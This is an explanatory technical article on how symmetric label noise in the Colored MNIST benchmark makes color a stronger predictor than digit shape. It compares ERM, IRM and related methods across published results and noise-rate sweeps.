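# Label noise in Colored MNIST and what it makes an invariance benchmark measure

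## Colored MNIST and the terms needed to read it

Colored MNIST is a small image dataset that machine learning researchers use to test whether a model relies on the right feature of its input. Each image is a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard grayscale dataset, recolored in red or green. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. The color matches the label most of the time in the training data but mostly contradicts it in the test data, so a model that relies on color does worse than chance on the test. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset along with the training method of the same name. Researchers still test new methods on versions of Colored MNIST, as Bai, Currie and colleagues did in *GRIT* (2025).

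Before coloring the digits, Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately give a quarter of them the wrong label. Much of what the benchmark measures depends on this easily missed step, and understanding why requires some vocabulary.

### Ordinary training, environments and two kinds of feature

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, here an image, and returns a prediction of its label y. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad a prediction is, and the average loss over a population of examples is the risk. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), puts all n training examples into one pool and adjusts f until the average loss is as small as possible:

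$$\text{average loss} = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Any regularity that lowers this average is worth using, whatever its origin. That does no harm as long as the training and test data come from the same distribution. ERM assumes that they do, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out.

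Arjovsky and colleagues use a thought experiment to show what happens otherwise. Most photographs of cows contain green pasture, and most photographs of camels contain desert. A network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Now suppose the cow pictures come from two countries, with cows on grass 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Comparing the countries shows that the strength of the link between grass and cows varies, while the animal's shape is related to the label in the same way in both. Pooling the pictures hides this difference and shows only that grass predicts cows.

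Each country's pictures form an environment, a subset of data gathered or generated under one set of conditions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives formal book reviews and informal tweets as an example from text. It describes an environment e as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, like the shape of the cow, and spurious if that relation changes between environments, like the grass.

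Neither definition requires an invariant feature to predict well. The feature can be right only some of the time, as long as it is right equally often in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues note that predicting from no features at all also counts as invariant, though it is less useful. In Colored MNIST, the invariant feature is a mediocre predictor by design.

Label noise means errors in the labels. Jo and colleagues call it symmetric when every training label has the same chance of flipping to the other class. That chance is the label noise rate, η, which is 0.25 in the original Colored MNIST.

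### IRM and its practical version

The goal behind invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a classifier that does well in the worst environment it could meet, including environments absent from training. Nobody can measure that directly. IRM therefore uses the training environments as evidence: it searches for a representation of the input on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every one of them. As a formula:

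$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

The representation Φ is a function that turns the raw image into features. The classifier w turns those features into a prediction, and w ∘ Φ applies Φ and then w. R^e is the risk in environment e, and 𝓔_tr is the set of training environments. The first half of the formula minimizes total risk. The constraint after "subject to" requires that no other classifier w̄ using the same representation has lower risk than w in any training environment. A representation that keeps the grass violates this constraint because the best way to use grass differs between the 80% country and the 90% country.

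Solving this exactly is hard, since every candidate Φ sets off a separate inner optimization for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty and call the result IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

In this version Φ is the whole model and outputs the prediction score, which is positive for one class, negative for the other, and further from zero when the model is more confident. The classifier w is a single number that multiplies the scores. It is fixed at 1, a "dummy" that training never changes. The gradient, written ∇, is the rate at which the risk in environment e would change if w moved slightly above or below 1. A gradient of zero means that 1 is the best multiplier for that environment. The penalty squares the gradient so that both positive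 and negative values count against the model, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. When λ is zero, only the ordinary risks remain.

A model that gives every image a score of zero has a penalty of zero, because multiplying a score of zero by any number leaves it at zero. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the risk term to rule out such trivial solutions.

### Building the dataset

The recipe has four steps, which apply to each MNIST image in turn.

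1. Give the image a preliminary label according to its digit: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The outcome is the final label, the one that counts in training and in scoring alike.
3. Copy the final label to get a color code, and flip the copy with probability p. This color flip rate is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.
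4. Print the digit in red if the code is 1 and in green if it is 0.

A handwritten 7 has the preliminary label 1 and keeps it as its final label 75% of the time. Otherwise, its final label is 0. The color depends on the final label, even when that label is wrong. In the training environment with p = 0.2, a 7 with the final label 1 is red 80% of the time, while a 7 with the final label 0 is green 80% of the time, the color usually given to low digits. In the test environment the colors are reversed, and a 7 with the final label 1 is green 90% of the time.

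The label noise rate is 0.25 in all three environments, so the relation between shape and label never changes. That makes shape the invariant feature and color the spurious one.

Later work has changed most of the other parts. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses a single training set with p = 0.1 instead of two environments, but keeps the 0.25 label flip and the reversal to 0.9. Grunenwald and colleagues adapt the design to text by inserting a word linked to the class before function words such as "the" and "of". The inserted word agrees with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. They also flip labels at a rate of 0.2.

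With these numbers the IRMv1 penalty is simple enough to work out by hand. Consider a model that uses only color and gives a score of +a to red digits and −a to green ones. Let q be the share of images in an environment whose color agrees with the label. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient in the penalty comes to

$$a\,\big(\sigma(a) - q\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

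where σ(a) is the probability that a score of a expresses. Leaving aside a = 0, the gradient vanishes only when the model's confidence equals its actual hit rate. For color the hit rate is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other, and no single a fits both. ERM on the pooled data would settle on a confidence of 0.85, or a ≈ 1.73. This is too confident for one environment and not confident enough for the other, and the gradients are about +0.087 and −0.087. For a model that reads shape perfectly, the hit rate is 0.75 in both environments. A score of about 1.10 fits both exactly, and the penalty is zero.

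The squares of those gradients are tiny, though, and the color model has the lower risk, about 0.85 summed over the two environments against 1.12 for the shape model. λ has to exceed roughly 19 for the shape model to score better than this particular color model. That fits the original code's schedule for λ. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022), which reused the code for a rival method, reports that λ stays low until epoch 190 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then jumps to a large value.

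### The 2019 results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, and reported the mean and standard deviation over ten runs. The table gives all their figures. Methods have changed since 2019, but these results made the benchmark well known.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
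| Random guessing (hypothetical) | 50 | 50 |
| Optimal invariant model (hypothetical) | 75 | 75 |
| ERM on grayscale images (oracle) | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

The 75% in the fourth row is the highest accuracy a shape-based model can achieve, because of the label flip. A digit's shape indicates only its preliminary label. The flips are random, so nothing in the handwriting shows which labels are wrong, and the model does best by always predicting the preliminary label. That prediction matches the final label in 75% of cases. The test labels contain the same noise as the training labels, so even a model that never misreads a digit is marked wrong on a quarter of the test images.

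The noise also shrinks the differences in accuracy between shape-based models. If such a model puts digits into the correct half with probability r, its expected test accuracy is 0.75r + 0.25(1 − r), or 0.25 + 0.5r, so a one-point difference in test accuracy corresponds to a two-point difference in r. The grayscale network in the last row, which the table calls an oracle because it never sees the color, scores 73.0%, so it must put about 96% of the digits into the correct half.

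More recent scores also cluster just under 75%, which is what flipping a quarter of the labels would produce. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares methods on a version of the dataset in which color agrees with the label 80% of the time. Five established methods for countering spurious correlations average between 73.5% and 74.1%, while ERM averages 38.2%.

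The ERM row needs a different baseline, a model that uses only color. Such a model would score 80% and 90% in the two training environments, 85% on average, and 10% in the test. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam et al., 2020) rebuilt the dataset and got almost the same results from ERM, with 84.9% in training and 10.5% in the test. The original training accuracy of 87.4% is slightly higher than color alone allows, so the network may also have fitted some individual training images. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) examined an ERM model's internal representations and found two separate clusters, one for each color.

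Such a model still learns something about shape. When Ramé and colleagues repeated the 2019 experiment, their ERM model scored 14.0% on the colored test digits but 71.0% on the same kind of digits in gray, nearly as high as a network trained without color. When color was present, it outweighed what the model had learned about shape.

IRM's 66.9% test accuracy is a large improvement on 17.1%, but its training accuracy is about 17 points lower. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the grayscale oracle does only slightly better than IRM. This understates the gap, which is six points when only 25 points separate guessing from the best possible accuracy. The result is also less stable than it looks in the table. Ramé and colleagues, who kept the original code and settings, got 65.6% from IRM with a standard deviation of 1.8, but Ahuja and colleagues got 62.8% with a standard deviation of 9.6. Grunenwald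 and colleagues acknowledge that it is still disputed whether IRM helps outside such constructed cases, and Ramé and colleagues treat Colored MNIST as only a proof of concept.

Arjovsky and colleagues constructed the dataset so that "the label is more strongly correlated with the color than with the digit". Any algorithm that only minimizes training error will therefore tend to exploit the color. The label flip causes this, because shape then predicts the label only 75% of the time, while color predicts it 80% or 90% of the time. Grunenwald and colleagues say they added noise to their text version for much the same reason, because the genuine signal would trivially dominate without it.

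Reversing the colors would penalize reliance on color even if every label were correct, and other benchmarks for spurious features leave the labels clean. If the purpose is to find out whether a model prefers shape to color, why does Colored MNIST include flipped labels?

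## How flipping labels makes color the better predictor

With clean labels, color can't improve the accuracy of a model that reads digits perfectly, because shape alone determines every label in both training and test data. Flipping some of the labels makes shape less predictive than color, where a feature's predictivity is the accuracy with which it alone predicts the label in the training data.

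A trained model can use both color and shape, so knowing which feature better predicts the label isn't enough to tell what the model will do. For instance, it might use shape to identify images whose color is misleading. Whether that works depends on how often color and shape are right or wrong on the same images.

### The four kinds of training image

ERM pools the two training environments. They are equally large, so the pooled color flip rate is 0.15, the average of 0.2 and 0.1. The label flip and the color flip are drawn independently, so the probability of each combination is the product of the two individual probabilities.

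| | Color matches the final label | Color does not match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the final label | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 | 0.75 |
| Shape does not match | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1 |

On a new image, a model can detect whether shape and color point to the same label, but not whether either is correct. They point to the same label on 67.5% of the images (0.6375 + 0.0375), and that label is correct 94.4% of the time. On the other 32.5%, they point to different labels, and color is right in 65.4% of these cases (0.2125 / 0.325) and shape in 34.6%. For example, the digit in an image of a green 7 points to label 1 and the color to label 0, and the final label is 0 almost two times in three.

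The best possible classifier therefore follows color whenever color and digit disagree. When they agree, both give the same prediction, so the classifier always predicts the same label as a model that ignores the digit. Its expected accuracy on new images from the training environments is 0.6375 + 0.2125, or 85%, and no network, however large, can have a higher one. In the test environment color matches the label only 10% of the time, so the same classifier scores 10%.

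Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reach this result by replacing each image with two bits, one for shape and one for color. With labels of +1 and −1, they calculate what ERM would learn from unlimited data under squared loss. The output is 0.8889 when both bits point to +1, and 0.3077 when color points to +1 and shape to −1. These are the 94.4% and 65.4% from above, rescaled to run from −1 to +1. Shape changes the size of the output, but its sign always matches the color, so the sign is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment. The test loss is 0.985, almost twice the 0.5 from always predicting zero.

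### Where color overtakes shape

The same calculation works for any label noise rate η and color flip rate p. Let s be +1 for a high digit and −1 for a low one, and let c be +1 for red and −1 for green. High and low digits are about equally common, so neither label starts with an advantage, and the log-odds of label 1 are

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1 \mid s,c)}{P(y=0 \mid s,c)} = s\,\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta} \;+\; c\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

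Each logarithm is the weight of one piece of evidence, and the weights add because the two flips are independent. With η = 0.25, shape has a weight of ln 3, about 1.10. With p = 0.15, color has a weight of about 1.73. When they agree, the sum is 2.83, which gives the label they both indicate a probability of 94.4%. When they disagree, color's weight is larger by 0.64, which gives the label color indicates a probability of 65.4%. A sufficiently flexible model trained by ERM with cross-entropy on enough data will approach these probabilities.

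Shape has the larger weight exactly when η is smaller than p. The probability that shape is right when the two disagree gives the same threshold:

$$P(\text{shape right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,p}{(1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p)}$$

This equals one half when η = p. The table shows the best classifier for the pooled training data at three noise rates, with p fixed at 0.15 in training and 0.9 in testing.

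| Label noise rate η | Weight of shape | Weight of color | Shape right when they disagree (training) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1.73 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 2.20 | 1.73 | 61.4% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.73 | 34.6% | 85% | 10% |

At η = 0, color adds nothing. Shape settles the label, and no amount of contrary evidence from color can change it.

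For η between 0 and p, color changes the model's confidence but not its decisions. At η = 0.10, the classifier always predicts the label that shape indicates, with 98.1% confidence if the color agrees and 61.4% if it does not. Its test accuracy is the same as a shape-only model's, but its average test cross-entropy is 0.76, against 0.33 for the shape-only model. Assigning each label a probability of 0.5 on every image would give a loss of only 0.69. The classifier's loss is higher than that, even though it is right on 90% of the test images, because it is usually very confident when it is wrong.

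Kamath and colleagues give an example from this range, with a label noise rate of 0.1 and color flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. ERM and the best shape-only predictor make identical decisions, but ERM has a squared loss of 0.28 in the test, compared with 0.18 for the shape-only predictor.

When η is above p, the best classifier bases every decision on color. Its test accuracy drops abruptly at this threshold, from about 85% just below η = 0.15 to 10% just above it. The drop does not appear in its training accuracy, which falls steadily to 85% as η approaches 0.15 and then stays there.

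The sharp drop comes from scoring yes-or-no decisions. Arjovsky and colleagues open their paper with a numerical example that has no such drop. A variable X₁ causes Y, with added noise of variance v, and Y in turn causes X₂, with added noise of variance 1. The best prediction of Y from both is

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{v+1}\,X_1 + \frac{v}{v+1}\,X_2$$

When v is close to zero, almost all the weight is on the cause, X₁. At v = 1, the noise in Y equals the noise in its copy, X₂, and the two weights are equal. At v = 10, one of the example's two training values, 10/11 of the weight is on X₂. Colored MNIST has the same structure, with shape as X₁ and color as X₂.

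Each training environment also has its own threshold, η = 0.1 in one and η = 0.2 in the other. The benchmark's label noise of 0.25 exceeds both, so a model trained on either environment alone would not learn to prefer shape. Ahuja and colleagues trained ERM on one environment at a time and got test accuracies of 10.9% and 10.1%.

This assumes the model never misreads a digit. Misreadings add errors to predictions from shape, whereas red and green are hard to confuse. A network that puts 96% of the digits into the correct half, as the 2019 grayscale network did, would reach the threshold at η ≈ 0.12 instead of 0.15 if its misreadings are spread evenly.

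The text benchmark of Grunenwald and colleagues suggests that the difference can matter. Their inserted word agrees with the label 80% of the time on average, and their label noise rate is 0.2, so the word and the text would be equally reliable for a classifier that interpreted the text perfectly. Theirs is far from perfect, since they train only a single linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small language model that they leave unchanged. On the two tasks with two classes, telling helpful from unhelpful book reviews and thrillers from romances, ERM had clearly learned to follow the word, scoring 11.7% and 14.7% in the test, where the word always points to the wrong label.

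### Why the order of the steps matters

Suppose the recipe set the color from the preliminary label and flipped the label afterwards, with the same label noise and color flip rates. Color would match the final label when neither flip happens (probability 0.6375) or when both happen and cancel out (0.0375). Its accuracy would be 67.5%, below shape's 75%.

No amount of noise below one half changes that order. In this version the accuracies are

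$$\text{shape: } \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1-2\eta}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{color: } \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1-2\eta)(1-2p)}{2}$$

Color's margin over chance is always 1 − 2p times shape's, or 70% of it when p = 0.15. More label noise shrinks both margins in the same proportion.

The change swaps two entries in the table of four kinds of image. Color alone is right on 3.75% of the images instead of 21.25%, and both features are wrong on 21.25% instead of 3.75%. Shape is then right 75% of the time, whether or not color agrees with it. The best classifier can therefore ignore color in both its decisions and its confidence, and it scores 75% in training and test.

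Label noise therefore creates the bias toward color only if color carries information about which labels are flipped. In the original recipe, a label has a 25% chance of being flipped overall, but the chance is 65.4% if the color contradicts the digit and 5.6% if it agrees. If the digits are colored before the labels are flipped, the chance is 25% in both cases.

Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about regression in their theoretical section. A model that uses every input will exploit the spurious part because that part contains extra information about the noise. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) shows when this happens for linear models. If the spurious variable is independent of the label noise, ERM and IRM both reach the ideal predictor. If it comes from the noise or from the noisy label, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data.

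The same paper tests variants of Colored MNIST with the usual color flip rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. In one variant, the color depends only on whether the label is flipped, not on what the label is. Color by itself then predicts the label no better than chance, because flips are equally likely for high and low digits. Combined with shape, color is as useful as in the original dataset, because a model can read the digit and reverse its answer whenever the color signals a flip. This rule gives 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test. ERM's test error was about 0.7, which is lower than the 0.9 this rule would produce but much worse than guessing, so color misled the model even though it had no correlation with the label by itself.

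Another variant in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* leaves the labels clean and selects combinations of digit and color so that color agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three environments. Color is as strongly correlated with the label as in the original, but it can't help predict label flips because there are none. ERM and IRM performed about equally well in the test.

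Information about which labels were flipped does no harm if it is equally reliable in every environment. In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) added a blue channel to Colored MNIST that sets the label noise rate to 0.25 when blue is off and 0.75 when it is on. That relation is the same in every environment, although the share of images with blue in them varies. A model that uses both shape and blue can score 75% in every environment by reversing its shape-based prediction whenever blue is on. A model that uses shape alone can score as little as 25% in the worst environment. Red and green mislead a model only because their relation to the label reverses at test time.

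### Predicted and reported accuracy

On the original benchmark, a classifier that used only color would be expected to get 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test, but Arjovsky and colleagues reported 87.4% and 17.1% for ERM. Chance doesn't plausibly explain these differences. With tens of thousands of training images, it would typically change training accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and Koyama and Yamaguchi got a similar test accuracy, 17.2%, from ERM on the same task.

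One possibility is that the network sometimes goes with shape when shape and color disagree. If it does so in a share x of those cases, the joint probabilities give

$$\text{training accuracy} = 0.85 - 0.10\,x \qquad\qquad \text{test accuracy} = 0.10 + 0.65\,x$$

Each percentage point of accuracy lost in training adds 6.5 points to test accuracy. The experiments by Ahuja and colleagues can be used to check this, because they include versions of the benchmark built from simple geometric shapes (Desprites) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In one of the clothing versions, small patches of noise at particular places in the image replace color. In the table, x is inferred from each test accuracy and then used to calculate the expected training accuracy.

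| ERM result | Test accuracy (%) | Inferred x | Implied training accuracy (%) | Reported training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues, Colored MNIST | 10.5 | 0.7% | 84.9 | 84.9 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, Colored Desprites | 10.0 | 0% | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, Colored Fashion MNIST | 22.5 | 19% | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, Fashion MNIST with noise patches | 20.1 | 16% | 83.4 | 83.5 |
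| Arjovsky and colleagues, Colored MNIST | 17.1 | 11% | 83.9 | 87.4 |

The first four rows fit to within about a tenth of a point. On the clothing pictures, ERM seems to have still relied partly on shape and lost the expected amount of training accuracy as a result. The 2019 result does not fit, because its training accuracy is 3.5 points higher than its test accuracy implies and 2.4 points higher than any rule based on shape and color could achieve.

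The most likely explanation is memorization, or fitting individual training examples, including mislabeled ones, through details that do not generalize. This is an inference from the totals, since nobody has reported which images the 2019 network got right. Small networks can memorize this kind of data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes training three-layer perceptrons for 1,000 steps, to zero error, on a version of Colored MNIST with flipped labels. Because the flips are random, a network can only reach zero error by fitting individual images.

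The original training setup makes partial memorization possible. Kamath and colleagues report that training ran for 501 steps on images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, with a penalty on large weights that discourages memorization, and that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the ERM settings arbitrarily. A different penalty or network size could explain why one implementation reached 87.4% training accuracy and another reached 84.9%.

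Memorization could also have raised the test score. A network that has learned to override color for particular training images will probably override it for some test images too. Color is wrong on 90% of the test images, so overriding it there usually gives the right answer, whatever the reason for doing so. Overriding it on a random 9% of them, regardless of shape, would be enough to produce the test score of 17.1%.

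The length of training may also matter. *Optimization-based Causal Estimation from Heterogenous Environments* (2021) suggests, from training curves on Colored MNIST, that a model first uses all the available information, including digit shape, and later relies more on color. A network whose training stopped early would then still rely partly on shape and do better in the test. But early stopping cannot explain a training accuracy above 85%, so it could only be part of the answer.

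Testing the 2019 network on new images from the two training environments would help separate these explanations, because memorized details are useless on new images. The network should score about 84% if its extra test accuracy came from using shape, and about 79% if it came from random departures from color. Arjovsky and colleagues did not report the network's accuracy on such images.

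## What ordinary training learns as the noise rate rises

The original Colored MNIST uses a single noise rate, so its results can't show whether ERM switches from shape to color at the rate predicted by the arithmetic. Experiments that raise the noise rate while keeping the spurious feature fixed can test this. They also suggest that noise pushes ERM toward spurious features in a second way, which works even when those features carry no information about which labels are wrong.

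### An inserted word in three kinds of text

The newest of these experiments come from Grunenwald and colleagues. Besides the book reviews and film plots, their text benchmark has a third task, sorting news articles into four topics. The inserted word is "moon" or "sun" in the reviews, "pine" or "ash" in the plots, and one of four color names in the news. As in Colored MNIST, the word follows the label after the flip, and in the test it always indicates the wrong label.

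The main experiments use a label noise rate of 0.2. In the two tasks with two classes, a model that read the text perfectly would therefore score 80% on the training labels, the same as a model that used only the word. The test labels are not flipped, unlike those of the original Colored MNIST, so a model that ignores the word could in principle score above 80% on them.

| Task | ERM, word usually right (%) | IRM, word usually right (%) | ERM, word always wrong (%) | IRM, word always wrong (%) |
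|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| News topics | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Film genres | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |

When the word usually predicts the label correctly, ERM scores about 81% on every task, close to what the word alone would give. IRM scores two to six points lower than ERM there, but 38 to 58 points higher in the test.

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the noise rate. The next table gives test accuracy when the word always indicates the wrong label, averaged over two strengths of correlation between the word and the label. IRM's penalty weight λ is 100 throughout.

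| Task | Method | η = 0 | η = 0.10 | η = 0.20 | η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | ERM | 41.2 | 24.8 | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| Book reviews | IRM | 67.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| News topics | ERM | 80.7 | 64.5 | 41.0 | 30.9 |
| News topics | IRM | 73.3 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Film genres | ERM | 51.6 | 35.0 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| Film genres | IRM | 68.5 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 73.8 |

ERM gets worse with each increase in noise, on every task. The stated reason for adding noise was to stop the genuine signal from trivially dominating, but with clean labels (the first column), that signal dominated only on the news task. ERM was already well below chance on the reviews and at chance on the film plots. It is hard to tell from a review's text whether the review is helpful, at least for a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so the inserted word was the better predictor even before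 any labels were flipped.

The decline is also gradual, whereas the calculation for Colored MNIST had a sudden drop. The difference is that almost every handwritten digit is clearly high or low, while texts vary in how strongly they point to a label. Suppose a text alone makes one of two labels likely with probability r, before any flips. Flipping labels at rate η changes that probability to

$$\eta + (1-2\eta)\,r$$

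Suppose the text favors one label and the inserted word favors the other, and the word matches the recorded label 80% of the time. An ideal classifier should follow the text only when the text alone gives its label more than a 0.8 probability of matching the recorded label. With clean labels, this requires r, the probability that the text's label is correct before noise is added, to exceed 0.8. At η = 0.10, r must exceed 0.875, which fewer texts will reach. At η = 0.20 even a completely unambiguous text only ties with the word, and at η = 0.25 no text can outweigh it. ERM's scores on the reviews and the film plots follow this pattern fairly well. The few texts it still gets right at the highest noise rates may be those where the word's signal is weak, for instance because they contain few function words to insert it before.

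The news results fit less well. At η = 0.20, ERM scores 41%, about half its clean-label score, as one might expect from a tie. At 0.25, its score should be close to zero but is 30.9%. The model may have had more trouble identifying which of four words had been inserted, but that is a guess.

Memorization can't explain these declines. The model has only 768 adjustable weights in the two-class tasks, and Grunenwald and colleagues trained it on at least 70,000 texts, so it can't fit many mislabeled texts individually. In the sweep, the model learns roughly what ERM would learn from unlimited data, which can be called the population effect. The noise makes the text weaker evidence about the label, while the word keeps its strength because it follows the noisy label.

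#### When the spurious feature is not an inserted word

In another set of experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues selected the training texts instead of inserting anything into them. Most of the selected romances had long plot descriptions and most of the thrillers had short ones, while the test set had the opposite pattern. ERM's accuracy fell from 54.2% with clean labels to 12.6% at η = 0.25. It also fell from 55.5% to 27.3% on the reviews, where the spurious feature was the star rating, and from 75.4% to 36.6% on the news, where it was article length.

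They don't say whether they flipped the labels before or after selecting the texts, but the results suggest that they flipped them first. If they had flipped them afterward, a text's length would carry no information about whether its label was flipped. An ideal classifier would then make the same decisions at every noise rate, and estimation errors would pull accuracy toward 50%, not down to 12.6%.

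A third set of experiments gives a rough contrast, but it reveals little about purely random flips because the inserted word tracks a hidden variable that also influences the label. In the noise sweep, ERM lost only three to nine points as η rose from 0 to 0.25. This comparison deserves less weight because ERM averages 75.2% on the reviews at η = 0.20 in that sweep but 50.1% in the main results for the same kind of experiment, and the paper does not explain the gap. ERM also beat IRM at every noise rate in this part of the sweep, as it did on the news with clean labels in the table above. This contradicts Grunenwald and colleagues' claim that all their versions of IRM consistently outperform ERM.

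### Colored MNIST at five noise rates

In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) ran a similar sweep on Colored MNIST with the usual color flip rates. They trained small convolutional networks for 5,000 steps and compared ERM with IRM, Mixup, GroupDRO, and V-REx. Mixup trains on blends of pairs of images, GroupDRO minimizes the loss in the worst training environment, and V-REx penalizes differences in risk between environments.

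The values in the second column of the table are calculated, as explained below. The last column gives the share of mislabeled training images on which the ERM network reproduces the wrong label. Qiao and Low use this share to measure memorization.

| Label noise rate η | Shape-only network, noisy test labels (calculated, %) | Best of the five methods (%) | IRM (%) | ERM (%) | Mislabeled training images fitted by ERM (%) |
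|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 97.1 | – |
| 0.05 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 26.6 |
| 0.10 | 87.8 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 77.8 | 31.7 |
| 0.15 | 83.1 | 82.3 | 76.6 | 63.1 | 53.7 |
| 0.25 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 39.5 | 74.5 |

With clean labels, the methods are within a point of each other, even though color agrees with the label 85% of the time in training. ERM is still level with IRM at η = 0.05, but by η = 0.25 it is more than 30 points behind.

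How much of this is the population effect depends on whether color copies the clean label or the flipped one, and on whether the test labels are also noisy. Qiao and Low write that they add noise to the training environments, which suggests that the test labels are clean. In their theory, the spurious feature is tied to the clean label and the noise is added afterwards. But they also say that a model using only color gets 85% training accuracy on Colored MNIST, which at η = 0.25 is true only if color copies the flipped label. They don't say which label color copies in the sweep itself.

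The scores suggest that the test labels are noisy too. If they were clean, a method that learned to rely on shape could score about 97% at any noise rate. Instead, the best score falls as the noise rises, by about as much as it would if the test labels were as noisy as the training labels. The second column shows the expected score of a network that puts 97.3% of digits into the correct half and is then marked against noisy labels. The best of the five methods is within 1.5 points of that score at every noise rate, which would be unlikely if the test labels were clean.

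The other clue is Mixup's score of 24.7%, with a standard error of 1.9. If color copied the clean label and the test labels were then flipped at a rate of 0.25, a model that always followed color would still score 30%, because some flips would turn its wrong answers into right ones. If color copied the flipped label, the same model would score 10%, so 24.7% would be unremarkable. The sweep therefore most likely used the original recipe, which flips the labels first, then assigns colors, and includes the noise in the test labels. Continuum, a software library that includes Colored MNIST, documents the steps in the same order.

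On that reading, part of ERM's decline comes from scoring it against noisier labels, not from what it learned. Its score drops by 58 points between η = 0 and η = 0.25, and a network that used only shape would lose 24 points over the same range because of the noisier labels alone.

The rest fits the population effect only loosely. In theory the best classifier follows shape until η reaches 0.15 and follows color after that. But ERM already scores ten points below a shape-only network at η = 0.10, where the best classifier still follows shape. At η = 0.25 ERM should score 10%, but it scores almost 40%. This higher score may come partly from how Qiao and Low chose their models. For each method they tried 20 combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on a small validation set from the test distribution, which favors networks that happened to rely less on color.

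Memorization could contribute to both discrepancies, because the arbitrary decisions it causes on new images pull accuracy toward 50% from either side.

The figures for mislabeled images support this, though they overstate how much the network memorized. If color copies the flipped label, it matches the wrong label on 85% of the mislabeled images, so a network can fit most of them just by following color. The test scores allow a rough correction. ERM's score of 39.5% at η = 0.25 implies that it followed shape in about 45% of the cases where shape and color disagreed. A network that did the same on the training images, without memorizing any of them, would reproduce about 46% of the wrong labels, compared with the reported 74.5%. At η = 0.05, the same calculation gives about 6%, compared with the reported 26.6%. Color therefore doesn't explain between 20 and 30 percentage points of the reported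 figures at both ends of the sweep.

Qiao and Low also extended training to 20,000 steps at η = 0.25. ERM, Mixup and GroupDRO went on to memorize the noisy labels, but IRM and V-REx mostly did not. This late memorization fits a mathematical analysis by Han, Huang and colleagues, *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, which found that a two-layer convolutional network first fits all the correctly labeled examples.

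### How memorization can favor the spurious feature

Qiao and Low argue that memorization is not neutral between shape and color, even though it makes up for the errors of either. Their argument covers the case where the spurious feature copies the clean label, so the feature carries no information about which labels were flipped and the population effect is absent.

The setting is a linear classifier with more weights than training examples. Each input has three parts: invariant features, spurious features, and many nuisance features, which are random numbers unrelated to the label. The invariant features separate the two classes perfectly when the labels are clean. The spurious features agree with the clean label in a fraction γ of the training examples, which is 1 − p in the notation used so far.

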